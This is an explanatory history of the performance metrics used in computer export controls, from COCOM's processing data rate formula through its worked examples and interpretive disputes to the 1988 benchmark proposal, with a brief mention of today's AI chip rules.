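# Performance metrics in computer export controls, from processing data rate to total processing performance

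## Why export controls needed a measure of computing power

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. They have covered powerful computers since the early Cold War, and since the 1970s at the latest officials have classified computers using a formula, called a performance metric. The exporter enters a machine's technical specifications into the formula to get a single number, the machine's rating, and compares it with a limit in the regulations. Governments have replaced their metrics several times because computers kept changing in ways the designers of the formulas had not foreseen. The latest versions apply to the chips that train and run AI systems.

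### Why computers came under control

Computers are dual-use goods, which the National Academies' *Glossary* of export control terms defines as products with both military and commercial applications. One customer can use a computer to forecast the weather, while another uses the same model to break codes. During the Carter administration, the Commerce Department refused the American firm Control Data a licence to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet Union. According to Time, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency were already using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret data from surveillance satellites, decipher intercepted codes and analyse tracking reports on Russian submarines.

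Nuclear weapons were the other long-standing concern. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) explains that a fast enough computer lets designers simulate a test explosion instead of setting one off. It also mentions the use of computers to design stealth aircraft and infrared trackers that detect incoming missiles. By the mid-1990s, military uses also included defending ships against cruise missiles and monitoring battlefields, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government.

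How much a computer contributes to any of this depends on what else the buyer has. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that a simulated explosion relies on data from real ones. Few countries have such data, and all of them guard it. For a country that has it, a fast machine reduces the number of tests needed and helps hide the country's progress. Similar concerns lie behind the AI chip rules. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, lists China's military modernisation among the capabilities the rules aim to restrict.

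### The agreed lists

One country's export control achieves little if another country sells the same machine. The United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. It was not based on a treaty and could not enforce its rules. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), there was probably no written founding agreement, and members undertook to follow rules they had adopted unanimously.

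COCOM kept three lists: a munitions list, an atomic energy list, and an industrial list for dual-use goods, which included computers. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item from the industrial list to a communist country had to ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection could block it. In 1977, approved exceptions for computers were worth $168 million, well over half the value of all approved exceptions.

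COCOM never published its lists, but some members' national lists were virtually identical, so exporters in those countries could read the agreed rules there. Members revised the COCOM lists periodically, at one time every three years. When doing so, they considered each item's military potential and, according to the CIA, how well the Soviet Union could make it without help.

COCOM ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which its members negotiated by July 1996, continued the common lists on looser terms. Each government decides on its own licences, and no member can veto another's sale. National rules still follow the agreed text after a delay. For example, the members changed the entry for computers in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching American rule a year later.

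That bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules; until 2002 its name was the Bureau of Export Administration. Commerce has the main responsibility for licensing dual-use computers, and with it, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes, the job of weighing trade against security. (GAO is the auditing agency of the US Congress.)

Controlling computer exports does not strictly require a formula, because governments can list the dangerous machines by name. Under a 1984 accord, the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest models this way. According to Goodman and colleagues' history of the accord, the approach worked less well over time because Washington published no written regulations for it and manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary.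 Officials also applied the controls to any new computer above a certain speed, so there was a threshold even then. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a published performance limit.

The spread of cheap personal computers also created a need for a measure. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed explicit approval, which made little sense once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million. In January 1985, under an agreement with 14 allies, the United States lifted controls on the Apple II and similar machines. It set the limits by data rate and memory size, as Lachica (1985) reported in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*. Any new model could then be checked against the same limits.

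### What the specifications describe

A processor handles information as bits (zeros and ones) in groups whose fixed size is called the word length. A 16-bit word can take 65,536 different values and a 64-bit word about 18 billion billion, so longer words allow much more precise calculation but need more circuitry. In a plain count of operations per second, adding two 16-bit numbers would count the same as adding two 64-bit numbers. Much of the argument over metrics has been about how to correct for this.

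The bits of a word can represent a number in two ways. In fixed-point arithmetic, the point that separates whole units from fractions stays at the same place in every word; whole numbers are the simplest case. In floating-point arithmetic, the word holds some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation (6.02 × 10²³). The usual 64-bit floating-point format carries about sixteen decimal digits and covers magnitudes from roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸. Physical simulations depend on floating-point arithmetic because they mix very large and very small quantities. Codebreaking relies far more on whole numbers and on logical operations, which compare or combine individual bits. A metric that counts only floating-point results may therefore give a good codebreaking machine a score near zero. Engineers measure floating-point operations per second in "flops"; a megaflop is a million per second and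 a teraflop is a trillion.

Processors also differ in how much work they do per instruction. A scalar processor performs one operation per instruction, so it needs 64 addition instructions to add two columns of 64 numbers. A vector processor, the type used in Cray supercomputers, has instructions that operate on whole columns, so it needs only one. On scientific programs, which mostly operate on such columns, vector machines came closer to their theoretical speed than scalar machines did.

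Instead of relying on one faster processor, a parallel computer uses several that work on parts of one problem at the same time. The processors may share a single memory, so that each can immediately read what another has written, or each may have its own memory and exchange messages with the others over a network. They are most separate in a cluster, which consists of complete, independent computers joined by cables and software. The weaker the connection, the longer processors wait for one another, and the less it makes sense to add up their speeds. The rule for combining several processors' ratings into one is called the aggregation rule.

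A computer's speed can mean either its peak performance or the speed it reaches in practice. Peak performance is the rate the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle, and anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. Engineers measure actual speed by running a standard program called a benchmark. The result is nearly always lower than the peak, often by a wide margin.

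### From specifications to a licence

The data sheet for an invented computer, the Delta 4, lists four processors with a shared memory. Each processor runs at 50 million cycles per second and can finish two 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. A simple formula, also invented, multiplies each processor's cycles per second by its results per cycle, then adds up the figures for all the processors.

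- Each processor rates 50 × 2 = 100 million operations per second.
- The whole machine rates 4 × 100 = 400 million.

Suppose the regulations set a control limit of 300 million for sales to country A and 1,000 million for sales to country B. The maker can ship the Delta 4 to B without a licence, but must apply for one to sell it to A.

The rating determines only whether an exporter must apply for a license. Officials then decide the application by asking who the buyer is, what the machine is for, and whether the buyer could get something comparable elsewhere. COCOM members usually approved such requests. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 exception requests, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Still, an application takes time, and a maker whose machine rates 290 does not have to file one.

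Small decisions early in the rating process can change whether a machine needs a licence. The data sheet may list two results per cycle when the processor achieves this only if an addition and a multiplication run at the same time, and someone has to decide whether that counts as two. Or the maker may sell the same four processors as four separate computers connected by an office network. If the aggregation rule covers only processors inside one machine, the rating falls from 400 to 100 and the sale to A needs no licence, although the buyer receives the same processors. The buyer loses very little if the parts of its program seldom need to communicate.

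### What a metric has to do

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating system for computer exports must be easy to complete, independent of software, and open to government audit, and it must produce a single number for each computer. In practice, exporters must also be able to find the inputs in published specifications. To serve the purpose of the controls, the metric must rank machines correctly by usefulness and continue to do so as designs change.

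Ranking computers in the right order matters more than setting the right limit, because one amendment can fix a badly placed limit but a wrong ranking needs a new formula. Suppose that the Delta 4, with a peak of 400, reaches only 120 on a real weapons simulation because its processors spend most of their time waiting for data. A vector machine with a peak of 250 reaches 200 on the same program. A limit of 300 would block export of the Delta 4 but allow export of the vector machine, even though the vector machine runs the simulation faster. Officials could block both by lowering the limit to 240 or allow both by raising it to 500, but no limit would block only the vector machine.

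Measuring delivered speed would rank computers more accurately for a chosen use, but it would make the rating depend on software. Gordon Bell, a prominent computer designer, argued for this approach in 1991, when the Commerce Department was preparing a new theoretical metric. In *If you like pointless exercises*, he wanted the department to take one or two benchmarks that the industry already used and to choose them according to what it feared, whether weapons calculations or decryption. But a better compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can by itself double the speed of a program on the same hardware, as Goodman, Levin and colleagues observed in *High-Performance Computing*. The hardware would then have two ratings. An auditor would also need access to a working machine, and an exporter who hopes for a low score has no reason to tune the benchmark to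 run faster. A National Academies report on evaluating supercomputers found no universally accepted metric, and found people using even the megaflop for several different things.

Another remedy is to keep the theoretical calculation but include more of the machine's features, such as the speed of its memory or of the connections between its processors. Each added term requires another figure, and manufacturers do not publish all of them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, calculating the metric that Bell attacked sometimes required proprietary design details, and even then experts disagreed about the correct value. The same difficulty has returned with the AI chip rules, which start from trillions of operations per second. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that makers of ordinary central processors seldom report this figure.

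A detailed formula is also more likely to become outdated, since each term contains a guess about how computers will be built. One such guess was that high performance would come from single machines. Around 2000 GAO reported that people had joined uncontrolled computers into clusters with two and a half times the performance at which a single machine needed a licence for countries of concern. Raising the limit would not have helped much, and government experts and industry representatives agreed that the metric itself was out of date. Whatever terms a public formula uses, engineers can calculate the rating as well as exporters can, and can design new products to stay under the limit.

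BIS settled for a reasonably accurate calculation that most exporters can do from sales literature. Whether that is good enough depends on an assumption that, according to Goodman and colleagues, underlies the whole policy, namely that computational performance matters most for the dangerous uses and that one number can express it.

These compromises have led to five metrics. The earliest, processing data rate, appears in *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, a presidential decision from before 1975.

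| Metric | Years in use | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Processing data rate (PDR) | before 1975 to 1991 | millions of bits per second |
| Composite theoretical performance (CTP) | 1991 to 2006 | millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) |
| Adjusted peak performance (APP) | since 2006 | weighted teraflops (WT) |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | since 2022, under this name since 2023 | trillions of operations per second × bit length |
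| Performance density (PD) | since 2023 | TPP per square millimetre of chip |

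## Processing data rate: the formula of the 1980s

### What officials used before it

Older control lists set several separate tests for digital computers instead of a single rating, and a computer that met any one of them was controlled. It was enough for the processor to have its own circuits for floating-point arithmetic, or for the internal memory to hold more than 0.6 million bits, about 75 kilobytes. The speed test was based on the bus, the set of wires that carries data between the processor, the memory and devices such as disks. The exporter added the number of bits per second the processor's bus could carry to a similar figure for input and output, and checked whether the sum exceeded 10.8 million.

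American officials used a bus rate for the largest machines too. In April 1971 President Nixon approved a new definition of "advanced computers", for which the United States required special assurances before export to France. *Redefinition of Advanced Computers* (Kissinger, 1971) gives the threshold as a maximum theoretical bus rate of 200 million bits per second.

A bus rate measures how fast data can travel, which is only loosely related to how fast a processor can calculate. Two machines with the same bus would score the same even if one multiplied ten times as fast. Kissinger also passed on an order to review whether the government should adopt new criteria for measuring advanced computers, with recommendations due by July 1971. By March 1974 officials were using processing data rate (PDR). That month, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), Nixon raised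 the PDR limit for a simplified procedure for exports to communist countries from 8 million to 32 million bits per second.

### The formula

The definition of PDR was part of the common COCOM list, so several countries included it in their national rules. Hong Kong, then a British colony, printed it in full in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988). The American text was nearly the same, judging by the passages from the October 1987 rules quoted in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989). Vivian Lawrence worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, and wrote the study for the office that ran the export controls.

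PDR measures how many bits of instructions and numbers a processor processes per second. The exporter calculates a floating-point rate and a fixed-point rate, each by dividing a number of bits by a time, and the higher of the two is the machine's PDR. In the versions of the formulas below, "operand" means the length of the numbers an instruction works on, and "addition" and "multiplication" mean the time the processor takes to do one addition or one multiplication.

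**Floating-point rate** = (0.85 × fixed-point instruction + 0.15 × floating-point instruction + 0.40 × fixed-point operand + 0.15 × floating-point operand) ÷ (0.85 × fixed-point addition + 0.09 × floating-point addition + 0.06 × floating-point multiplication)

**Fixed-point rate** = (0.85 × addition instruction + 0.15 × multiplication instruction + 0.55 × fixed-point operand) ÷ (0.85 × fixed-point addition + 0.15 × fixed-point multiplication)

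With lengths in bits and times in microseconds (millionths of a second), the result comes out in millions of bits per second, or Mbit/s.

The weights on the times add up to 1 in each formula, so the denominator of the floating-point rate is the average time per instruction in a hypothetical program made up of 85% fixed-point additions, 9% floating-point additions and 6% floating-point multiplications. The numerator is the average length of an instruction plus roughly half the length of an operand. The regulations do not explain why these weights were chosen. Lawrence wanted officials to write down the reasoning behind the definitions, because exporters had no other guidance when a new machine did not fit the text.

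### A worked example

Suppose a computer has 32-bit instructions throughout, 16-bit fixed-point operands and 32-bit floating-point operands. It takes 0.1 microseconds for a fixed-point addition, 0.2 for a floating-point addition and 0.3 for a floating-point multiplication. Its floating-point rate is calculated as follows.

- Instructions contribute 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 = 32 bits.
- Operands contribute 0.40 × 16 + 0.15 × 32 = 11.2 bits.
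- The average time is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.121 microseconds.
- The rate is 43.2 ÷ 0.121, or about 357 Mbit/s.

If a fixed-point multiplication takes 0.3 microseconds, the fixed-point rate is 40.8 ÷ 0.13, or about 314 Mbit/s. The floating-point rate is higher, so the computer has a PDR of 357.

Suppose the maker fits a better floating-point unit, which halves both floating-point times. A program that did only floating-point arithmetic would finish in half the time, but the average time in the formula falls only from 0.121 to 0.103 microseconds. The rating rises by 17%, to about 419. The table compares this with other changes to the same machine.

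| Change to the original machine | PDR (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 357 |
| Both floating-point times halved | 419 |
| Instructions of 48 bits instead of 32, at the same speed | 489 |
| Floating-point arithmetic that takes no time at all | 508 |
| Fixed-point addition time halved | 550 |

The rating cannot exceed 508 while fixed-point addition takes 0.1 microseconds, however fast the floating-point unit becomes. Halving the addition time raises it more. Lengthening the instructions also raises the rating more than doubling the floating-point speed does, although it adds nothing to the arithmetic the machine can perform. Instructions account for 32 of the 43.2 bits in the original calculation.

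The formula is a poor fit for scientific computers, which customers buy for their floating-point speed. The program it assumes looks more like office work, mostly counting and adding with an occasional calculation. A company could make its machine far more useful for simulating explosions or airflow without changing its rating much.

For a processor without fixed-point instructions, the formula weights only the bits in floating-point instructions and operands, and the time becomes 0.94 × floating-point addition time + 0.06 × floating-point multiplication time. General-purpose computers use fixed-point arithmetic to count and to locate data in memory, so this version would have applied mainly to specialised equipment.

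A machine with no addition or multiplication instructions has a PDR of zero. Lawrence noted that the metric counted only arithmetic. A special-purpose codebreaking machine could therefore be very fast and still have a low rating.

### Which lengths and times count

Many computers can work with operands of several lengths. Under the Hong Kong regulations, the exporter enters the shortest length the machine offers, but no less than 16 bits for fixed-point operands and 30 bits for floating-point ones. Lawrence objected that short operands were not the most important kind for many scientific calculations, and that the rule ignored any extra speed a machine had on longer ones. She suggested that using the highest rate over all operand lengths would better reflect the abilities that mattered.

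The rule could also lower a computer's rating when a capability was added. If the machine in the worked example handled only 64-bit floating-point operands, at the same speeds, it would rate about 397. Adding a 32-bit format that ran no faster would bring the rating back down to 357, a drop of 10%.

The formula uses the length of the shortest instruction that can refer directly to any location in main memory. A larger memory needs longer addresses, so this part of the formula partly reflects memory size. If a machine needs several instructions to do what the formula assumes one can do, the exporter enters 16 bits plus the length of a full memory address, or 40 bits for a machine with 24-bit addresses.

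Instruction times come from the manufacturer's published or certified figures. The exporter uses the fastest suitable instruction under favourable conditions. Under the Hong Kong regulations, the instruction and one of the numbers are already in the fastest part of the memory, the other number is in the accumulator (where the processor keeps a running result), and the result stays there. If the manufacturer publishes only a maximum and a minimum time, the exporter adds the maximum to twice the minimum and divides by three. An addition that takes between 0.2 and 0.8 microseconds therefore counts as 0.4 microseconds.

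Some early microprocessors could not add 16-bit numbers in one step. For these, exporters had to use the time of the fastest available multi-step addition routine, so a quick 8-bit addition could not count as a 16-bit one. A similar rule covered processors without a multiplication instruction.

One correction concerned the cache, a small, fast memory that holds the data and instructions a processor is likely to need next. When something is missing from the cache, the processor has to wait for the slower main memory. The Hong Kong regulations set a fixed hit rate, meaning the share of occasions on which the processor finds what it needs, for each size of cache below 64 kilobytes:

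| Cache size (kilobytes) | Assumed hit rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.75 |

Suppose the example machine has an 8-kilobyte cache, and each operation takes 0.4 microseconds longer when neither the instruction nor the operand is in it. The assumed delay is 15% of 0.4, or 0.06 microseconds per operation. This raises the average time from 0.121 to 0.181 microseconds and lowers the PDR from 357 to about 239. According to Lawrence, the American rules of October 1987 did not include this delay, so an exporter following them would have reported 357.

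### Several processors

For a computer with more than one processor, exporters calculated the total processing data rate. The rule depended on whether the processors had direct access to a common main memory. If they did, the exporter took the highest PDR and added 0.75 times the PDR of each of the others. Four processors like the one in the example would have a total PDR of 357 + 3 × 0.75 × 357, or about 1,160 Mbit/s. The 25 percent reduction presumably allowed for time lost when processors competed for the same memory.

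The rules did not add together the ratings of processors that shared no memory. Each counted as a separate computer, so four connected by a network would still rate 357 each. The rules defined a "cumulative" total, the sum over everything in one sale, but not every limit used it, and a machine with sixteen processors could qualify for a licence when one with two of the same processors did not.

Another provision covered central processors made up of several microprocessor chips. The exporter added the full ratings of those chips, leaving out any that only ran the screen, the keyboard or the input and output. Four chips rated at 357 Mbit/s each would make a processor of 1,428 Mbit/s, compared with 1,160 Mbit/s for four separate processors on a shared memory. The exporter therefore had to decide what counted as one processor before calculating the rating.

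### The limits

Export controls seldom relied on PDR alone. A table of permitted sales accompanied Nixon's 1974 decision, and a copy is among the papers in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). It pairs the PDR limit of 32 Mbit/s with a memory limit of 4.72 million bits, about 590 kilobytes. For systems that communist countries built themselves with Western magnetic storage equipment, the limits are 8 Mbit/s and 2.36 million bits. A fast processor with very little memory is of limited use for large problems, so a memory limit could cover some of what the PDR formula missed.

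The 1974 decision also ended the separate treatment of China in computer exports. The same restrictions were to apply to China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, but the limits later differed widely.

New COCOM rules for exports to the Soviet bloc took effect on 1 January 1985. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) described a procedure that became stricter as PDR increased. Governments could license machines of 5 to 15 Mbit/s on their own authority, reporting the sales to COCOM each month. Machines of 28 to 48 Mbit/s went through a 30-day review by the other members, who were to look favourably on a suitable civilian buyer. Every member had to approve sales of machines of 48 Mbit/s or more. Defense Department officials called 48 the "red line" for mainframes (large central computers). Commerce Department officials insisted that COCOM had rejected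 the idea of a red line, but accepted that 48 was a threshold in practice.

Under the American rules of October 1987, as quoted by Lawrence, a computer exported to China could have a total PDR of up to 155 Mbit/s with up to 72 million bits of main memory, or up to 100 Mbit/s with up to 134.5 million bits. The government had revised these figures by the time her study appeared in February 1989.

Tech Monitor reported that the limit then rose from 285 to 550 Mbit/s for China and from 48 to 78 Mbit/s for the Soviet bloc. The change must have come after October 1987 and before PDR ended in 1991. The limit for bulk sales of personal computers to China rose from 15 to 116 Mbit/s at the same time. According to Tech Monitor, most of Digital Equipment's VAX minicomputers and most Unix workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) could now be exported to China.

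| Date | Destination | PDR limit (Mbit/s) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 1974 | Communist countries | 8 | Simplified American procedure |
| March 1974 | Communist countries | 32 | Simplified American procedure |
| January 1985 | Soviet bloc | 48 | Unanimous COCOM approval from this level |
| October 1987 | China | 155 or 100, depending on memory | Eligibility for an American licence |
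| Between October 1987 and 1991 | China | 285, then 550 | General limit on computer sales |
| Between October 1987 and 1991 | Soviet bloc | 48, then 78 | General limit on computer sales |

The machine in the worked example, rated at 357, exceeded the old limit for China but fell within the new one. It would still have met the new limit with floating-point arithmetic twice as fast. With fixed-point addition twice as fast, its exact rating would have been 550.3, slightly over the new limit. All of these versions had ratings more than four times the limit for the Soviet bloc.

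Processing data rate was easy to misread, even for people who followed the industry. Tech Monitor estimated that 550 Mbit/s was equivalent to about 17 million instructions per second on a 32-bit processor. That is roughly 550 divided by 32, which leaves out the operands. The fixed-point formula counts at least 40.8 bits for a 32-bit instruction, so the true figure would have been nearer 13 million.

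Separate limits covered computers inside other products, such as medical scanners. The Hong Kong regulations allowed a total PDR of up to 100 Mbit/s for all computers "embedded" in a product, but a computer that was merely "incorporated" in the product could not exceed 15 Mbit/s. Both categories had further conditions. Which term applied made a large difference to the limit, but in Mann's report a Commerce Department official had described the definition of "embedded" as vague.

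### What counted as a supercomputer

The rules for supercomputers were largely separate from these limits. They also covered sales to friendly countries, because the United States worried that Soviet scientists might use a Western machine without moving it. In March 1984 senior American officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan. Under the resulting understanding, both governments made foreign sales conditional on barring citizens of COCOM-embargoed countries from using the machines.

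The papers in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) describe this understanding in some detail but give no numerical definition of a supercomputer, in PDR or megaflops. A CIA briefing defined supercomputers only in words, as the "fastest and most powerful scientific computing systems available". The papers report 109 American-built supercomputers worldwide outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States.

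The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) states that the Commerce and State Departments and other agencies had continued to apply supercomputer controls at 100 megaflops. The 1985 papers do not show whether Japan had agreed to this working threshold. Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone defined supercomputers by PDR.

PDR would have been a bad choice for identifying supercomputers. The machine in the worked example reaches about 4 megaflops when it alternates between additions and multiplications. If a new floating-point unit performed either operation in 0.01 microseconds, the machine would reach 100 megaflops, the American threshold for a supercomputer. Its PDR would rise from 357 to only about 499, below the limit that eventually applied to ordinary computer sales to China. The example is extreme, since real supercomputers were also fast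 at fixed-point arithmetic and would have rated much higher. But it shows how poorly the formula could distinguish an ordinary computer from one with exceptional floating-point speed.

The megaflop threshold had a different weakness in that it did not rise as computers got faster. The National Academies subpanel reported that experts expected desktop computers to pass 100 megaflops in 1991. The number of sites to police would then have grown from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The subpanel favoured a limit that rose with the technology, such as one covering a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines as measured by benchmarks. In June 1991 the United States and Japan instead announced a new fixed limit, which the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) gives as 195 million theoretical operations per second, the unit of the metric that replaced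 PDR.

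## Parallel machines, disputed readings and the 1988 benchmark proposal

Two engineers with the same manual could arrive at different processing data rates for the same computer. The definitions behind the formula had developed over 15 to 20 years, and by the late 1980s computer designs had advanced well beyond them. After disagreements over the correct reading, the Defense Department drafted a *PDR Handbook* with six worked examples, producing one draft in September 1986 and another in June 1988. In her February 1989 study for the Commerce Department, Lawrence considered the handbook a good start but thought some of its interpretations were inconsistent and others poorly justified. One example mistakenly combined instruction lengths that assumed a small memory with execution times that assumed a large one.

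### How one machine could have several ratings

Exporters had to assume that an instruction and one of its operands were already in the computer's "most immediate storage". The American definition of this term mentioned caches and stacks but not registers, the small storage cells inside the processor that are faster than any cache. The Defense Department counted registers in one of its examples and left them out in another. Lawrence saw problems with both readings. If registers did not count, a machine with many registers instead of a cache would be underrated. If they did count, the exporter would combine the time of a short, fast register instruction with the length of a longer instruction, because the rule on length referred to instructions that can reach all of main memory.

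The regulations were ambiguous about base registers. A base register holds an address that the processor adds to the shorter address in an instruction, so that short instructions can reach a large memory. The regulations required exporters to include the time for this addition and the bits "necessary to use the base register". This phrase could mean the bits that identify the register, the bits stored in it, or the full address that results. In one handbook example, reaching all of memory took a 20-bit address, but the Defense Department counted 16 bits and no extra time. It assumed that the operands lay in the same segment of memory, although nothing in the example supported this.

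In a pipelined processor, one operation starts before the previous one has finished, so the first result takes the full time and the others follow at short intervals. In three examples where the processor fetched each instruction ahead of time, the Defense Department ignored the initial delay, as if the sequence never ended. In a fourth, the department assumed that an arithmetic pipeline had to restart each time it had used every set of registers. Lawrence pointed out that the processor could return to the first set as soon as that set was free, which would shorten the calculated execution time by 25%.

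A coprocessor is a second unit that takes over some of the main processor's instructions, typically the floating-point ones. The Defense Department treated a microprocessor and its coprocessor as one processor because they shared a stream of instructions. In some pairs both chips can work at the same time, while in others one waits for the other, and exporters had no guidance on how to account for this difference. The number of bits to count was also open to dispute. One machine in the handbook accepted 16-bit whole numbers but converted them to 32 bits internally. The Defense Department counted 32 bits, but Lawrence considered 16 equally reasonable.

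The table applies these disputes to the machine from the worked example, which had a PDR of 357 Mbit/s.

| Disputed point | Assumption about the example machine | PDR under two readings (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | A fixed-point addition takes 0.05 microseconds from registers and 0.1 from the cache | 357 without registers, 550 with them |
| Base registers | They add 4 address bits and 0.02 microseconds to every operation | 357 ignoring both, 335 counting both |
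| Pipelining | Every execution time is 25% shorter if the pipeline never restarts | 357 with restarts, 476 without |
| Coprocessor | All floating-point work can overlap with fixed-point work | 357 ignoring the overlap, 508 counting it |
| Operand length | The machine converts 16-bit operands to 32 bits | 357 at 16 bits, 410 at 32 |

The figure of 550 uses the 32-bit length of the memory instruction. If the register instructions were 16 bits long and the exporter used that length too, the rating would fall to 346, slightly below its original value. The Defense Department always took length and time from the same instruction, but the regulations did not expressly require this. With base registers, the two corrections have opposite effects on the rating. Counting the extra bits without making the other correction would raise it to 390.

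The definitions were almost impossible to apply to SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) machines, which apply one instruction to many data items at once. A control unit fetches each instruction and broadcasts it to many processing elements, which find the operands in their own memories. The instruction and the operand are therefore never in the same "most immediate storage". It was also unclear whether an element without its own control unit was a central processing unit. If it was, each element of a 1,000-element machine would be rated separately, and the whole machine would score no more than one element. An evaluator who treated the machine as a single processor and divided its addition time by 1,000 would get a figure about a thousand times higher. Lawrence suggested that such machines might need their own rule for the total.

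### Sixteen processors or two

The rule for calculating the total processing data rate of ordinary parallel machines could rank them in the wrong order. Lawrence showed this with two machines built from the same processor, rated at 88 Mbit/s. One was a hypercube, in which each processor has its own memory and exchanges messages with a few neighbours. In the other, the processors shared a memory. She tested both against the China limits of October 1987 (155 Mbit/s with 72 Mbit of memory, or 100 Mbit/s with 134.5 Mbit). The limits were already out of date, and she used the case only to illustrate the flaw in the definitions.

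| | Hypercube | Shared-memory machine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16 | 2 |
| Memory | 16 × 8 = 128 Mbit | 80 Mbit |
| Total PDR under the rules | 88 Mbit/s, each processor alone | 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 Mbit/s |
| Plain sum of the ratings | 1,408 Mbit/s | 176 Mbit/s |
| Eligible for a licence | Yes | No |

The two-processor machine narrowly failed to qualify. Its rating of 154 was within the first limit, but its memory was 8 Mbit too large. The second limit allowed the memory but not the rating. The machine would have qualified with 72 Mbit. A third processor would have raised its rating to 220, too high for either limit, yet the hypercube was still eligible with sixteen processors. If those sixteen had shared a memory, their rating would have been 1,078.

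The cumulative total for the whole sale would have caught the hypercube at 1,408, but the China limits did not use it.

Some machines fell between the two designs. Lawrence described one in which each processor had its own memory but could also read the others' directly, with a longer delay. The rules did not specify whether such memories counted as separate or shared. The handbook added another uncertainty. According to the Defense Department, the formula for shared memory assumed that the memory and bus were fast enough to keep all the processors busy. An exporter could read this as permission to claim a lower rating for a machine with a slow bus, but the regulations gave no basis for doing so.

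Whether the hypercube deserved a high rating depended on how much its processors had to communicate when running the buyer's program. A committee of computer scientists had considered this question the year before.

### The four tests of the 1988 committee

The Commerce Department's export office had asked the National Bureau of Standards, soon to become the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whether running real programs could replace parts of the formula. The bureau convened six specialists on 28 April 1988, after a month of discussion by electronic mail. Four came from the Energy Department's laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, one from NASA and one from the bureau itself. Their report, Bailey, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations*, proposed four tests. (FPDR was the floating-point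 version of the processing data rate.)

**Toward Peak Performance** measures how fast the complete machine solves 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. By the usual count this takes about 670 million floating-point operations, so a machine that finishes in 6.7 seconds runs at 100 megaflops. Manufacturers could choose any method and tune the program by hand, as long as the answer was correct. The committee abbreviated the name to TPP, but the test is unrelated to total processing performance, the metric for AI chips.

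VECOPS, from Los Alamos, times simple floating-point operations, such as multiplying two columns of numbers together, on vectors about 10 to 1,000 elements long.

The scalar tests are five short programs from a Livermore collection, chosen to show how the machine performs on work that does not suit vector instructions.

**LOGICB**, from NASA, resembles VECOPS but performs logical operations on 64-bit words in place of arithmetic.

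A weapons laboratory's own records show why the committee wanted the last two. Bailey and colleagues printed measurements from a four-processor Cray X-MP at Los Alamos over 64 hours of production work in November 1987:

| Share of operations | Scalar | Vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 3% | 28% | 31% |
| Other | 27% | 42% | 69% |

A count of megaflops would have left out more than two thirds of this supercomputer's operations. The figures also make the PDR formula look slightly more reasonable, because its hypothetical program, with 15% floating-point operations, was closer to scientific work than it appears. But 70% of the operations at Los Alamos were vector operations, and the PDR rules had no explicit provision for a processor that works on several pairs of numbers at once.

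VECOPS and LOGICB produce a result for every operation at every vector length, far more numbers than a licensing officer could use. The committee proposed to summarise them with two quantities that the computer scientists Hockney and Jesshope had introduced. The first, r∞, is the speed the machine approaches on very long vectors. The second, n½, is the vector length at which it reaches half that speed. Together they give an approximate speed for any length n:

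**speed = r∞ × n ÷ (n + n½)**

A machine with an r∞ of 200 megaflops and an n½ of 50 would reach about 190 megaflops on vectors of 1,000 elements but only 33 on vectors of 10. The average floating-point vector in the Los Alamos measurements had 46 elements. At that length, the machine would run at 96 megaflops, less than half its nominal speed.

### Scoring for the buyer's best case

The committee wanted a separate limit for each test, though it proposed no values. Combining the results into one score requires assuming how much of each kind of work the buyer will do, which export officials often do not know. With separate limits, a machine that is slow at floating-point arithmetic but very fast at logical operations could still exceed one of them.

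Bailey and colleagues treated export control as a game against an opponent and adopted the minimax principle, which means minimising the most that the other side can gain. A foreign buyer with a military project would choose the machine best suited to that project, so officials should assume a good match between machine and program rather than the typical performance that ordinary buyers test for. The committee therefore averaged only the better results within each set of tests, such as the best three of the five scalar programs.

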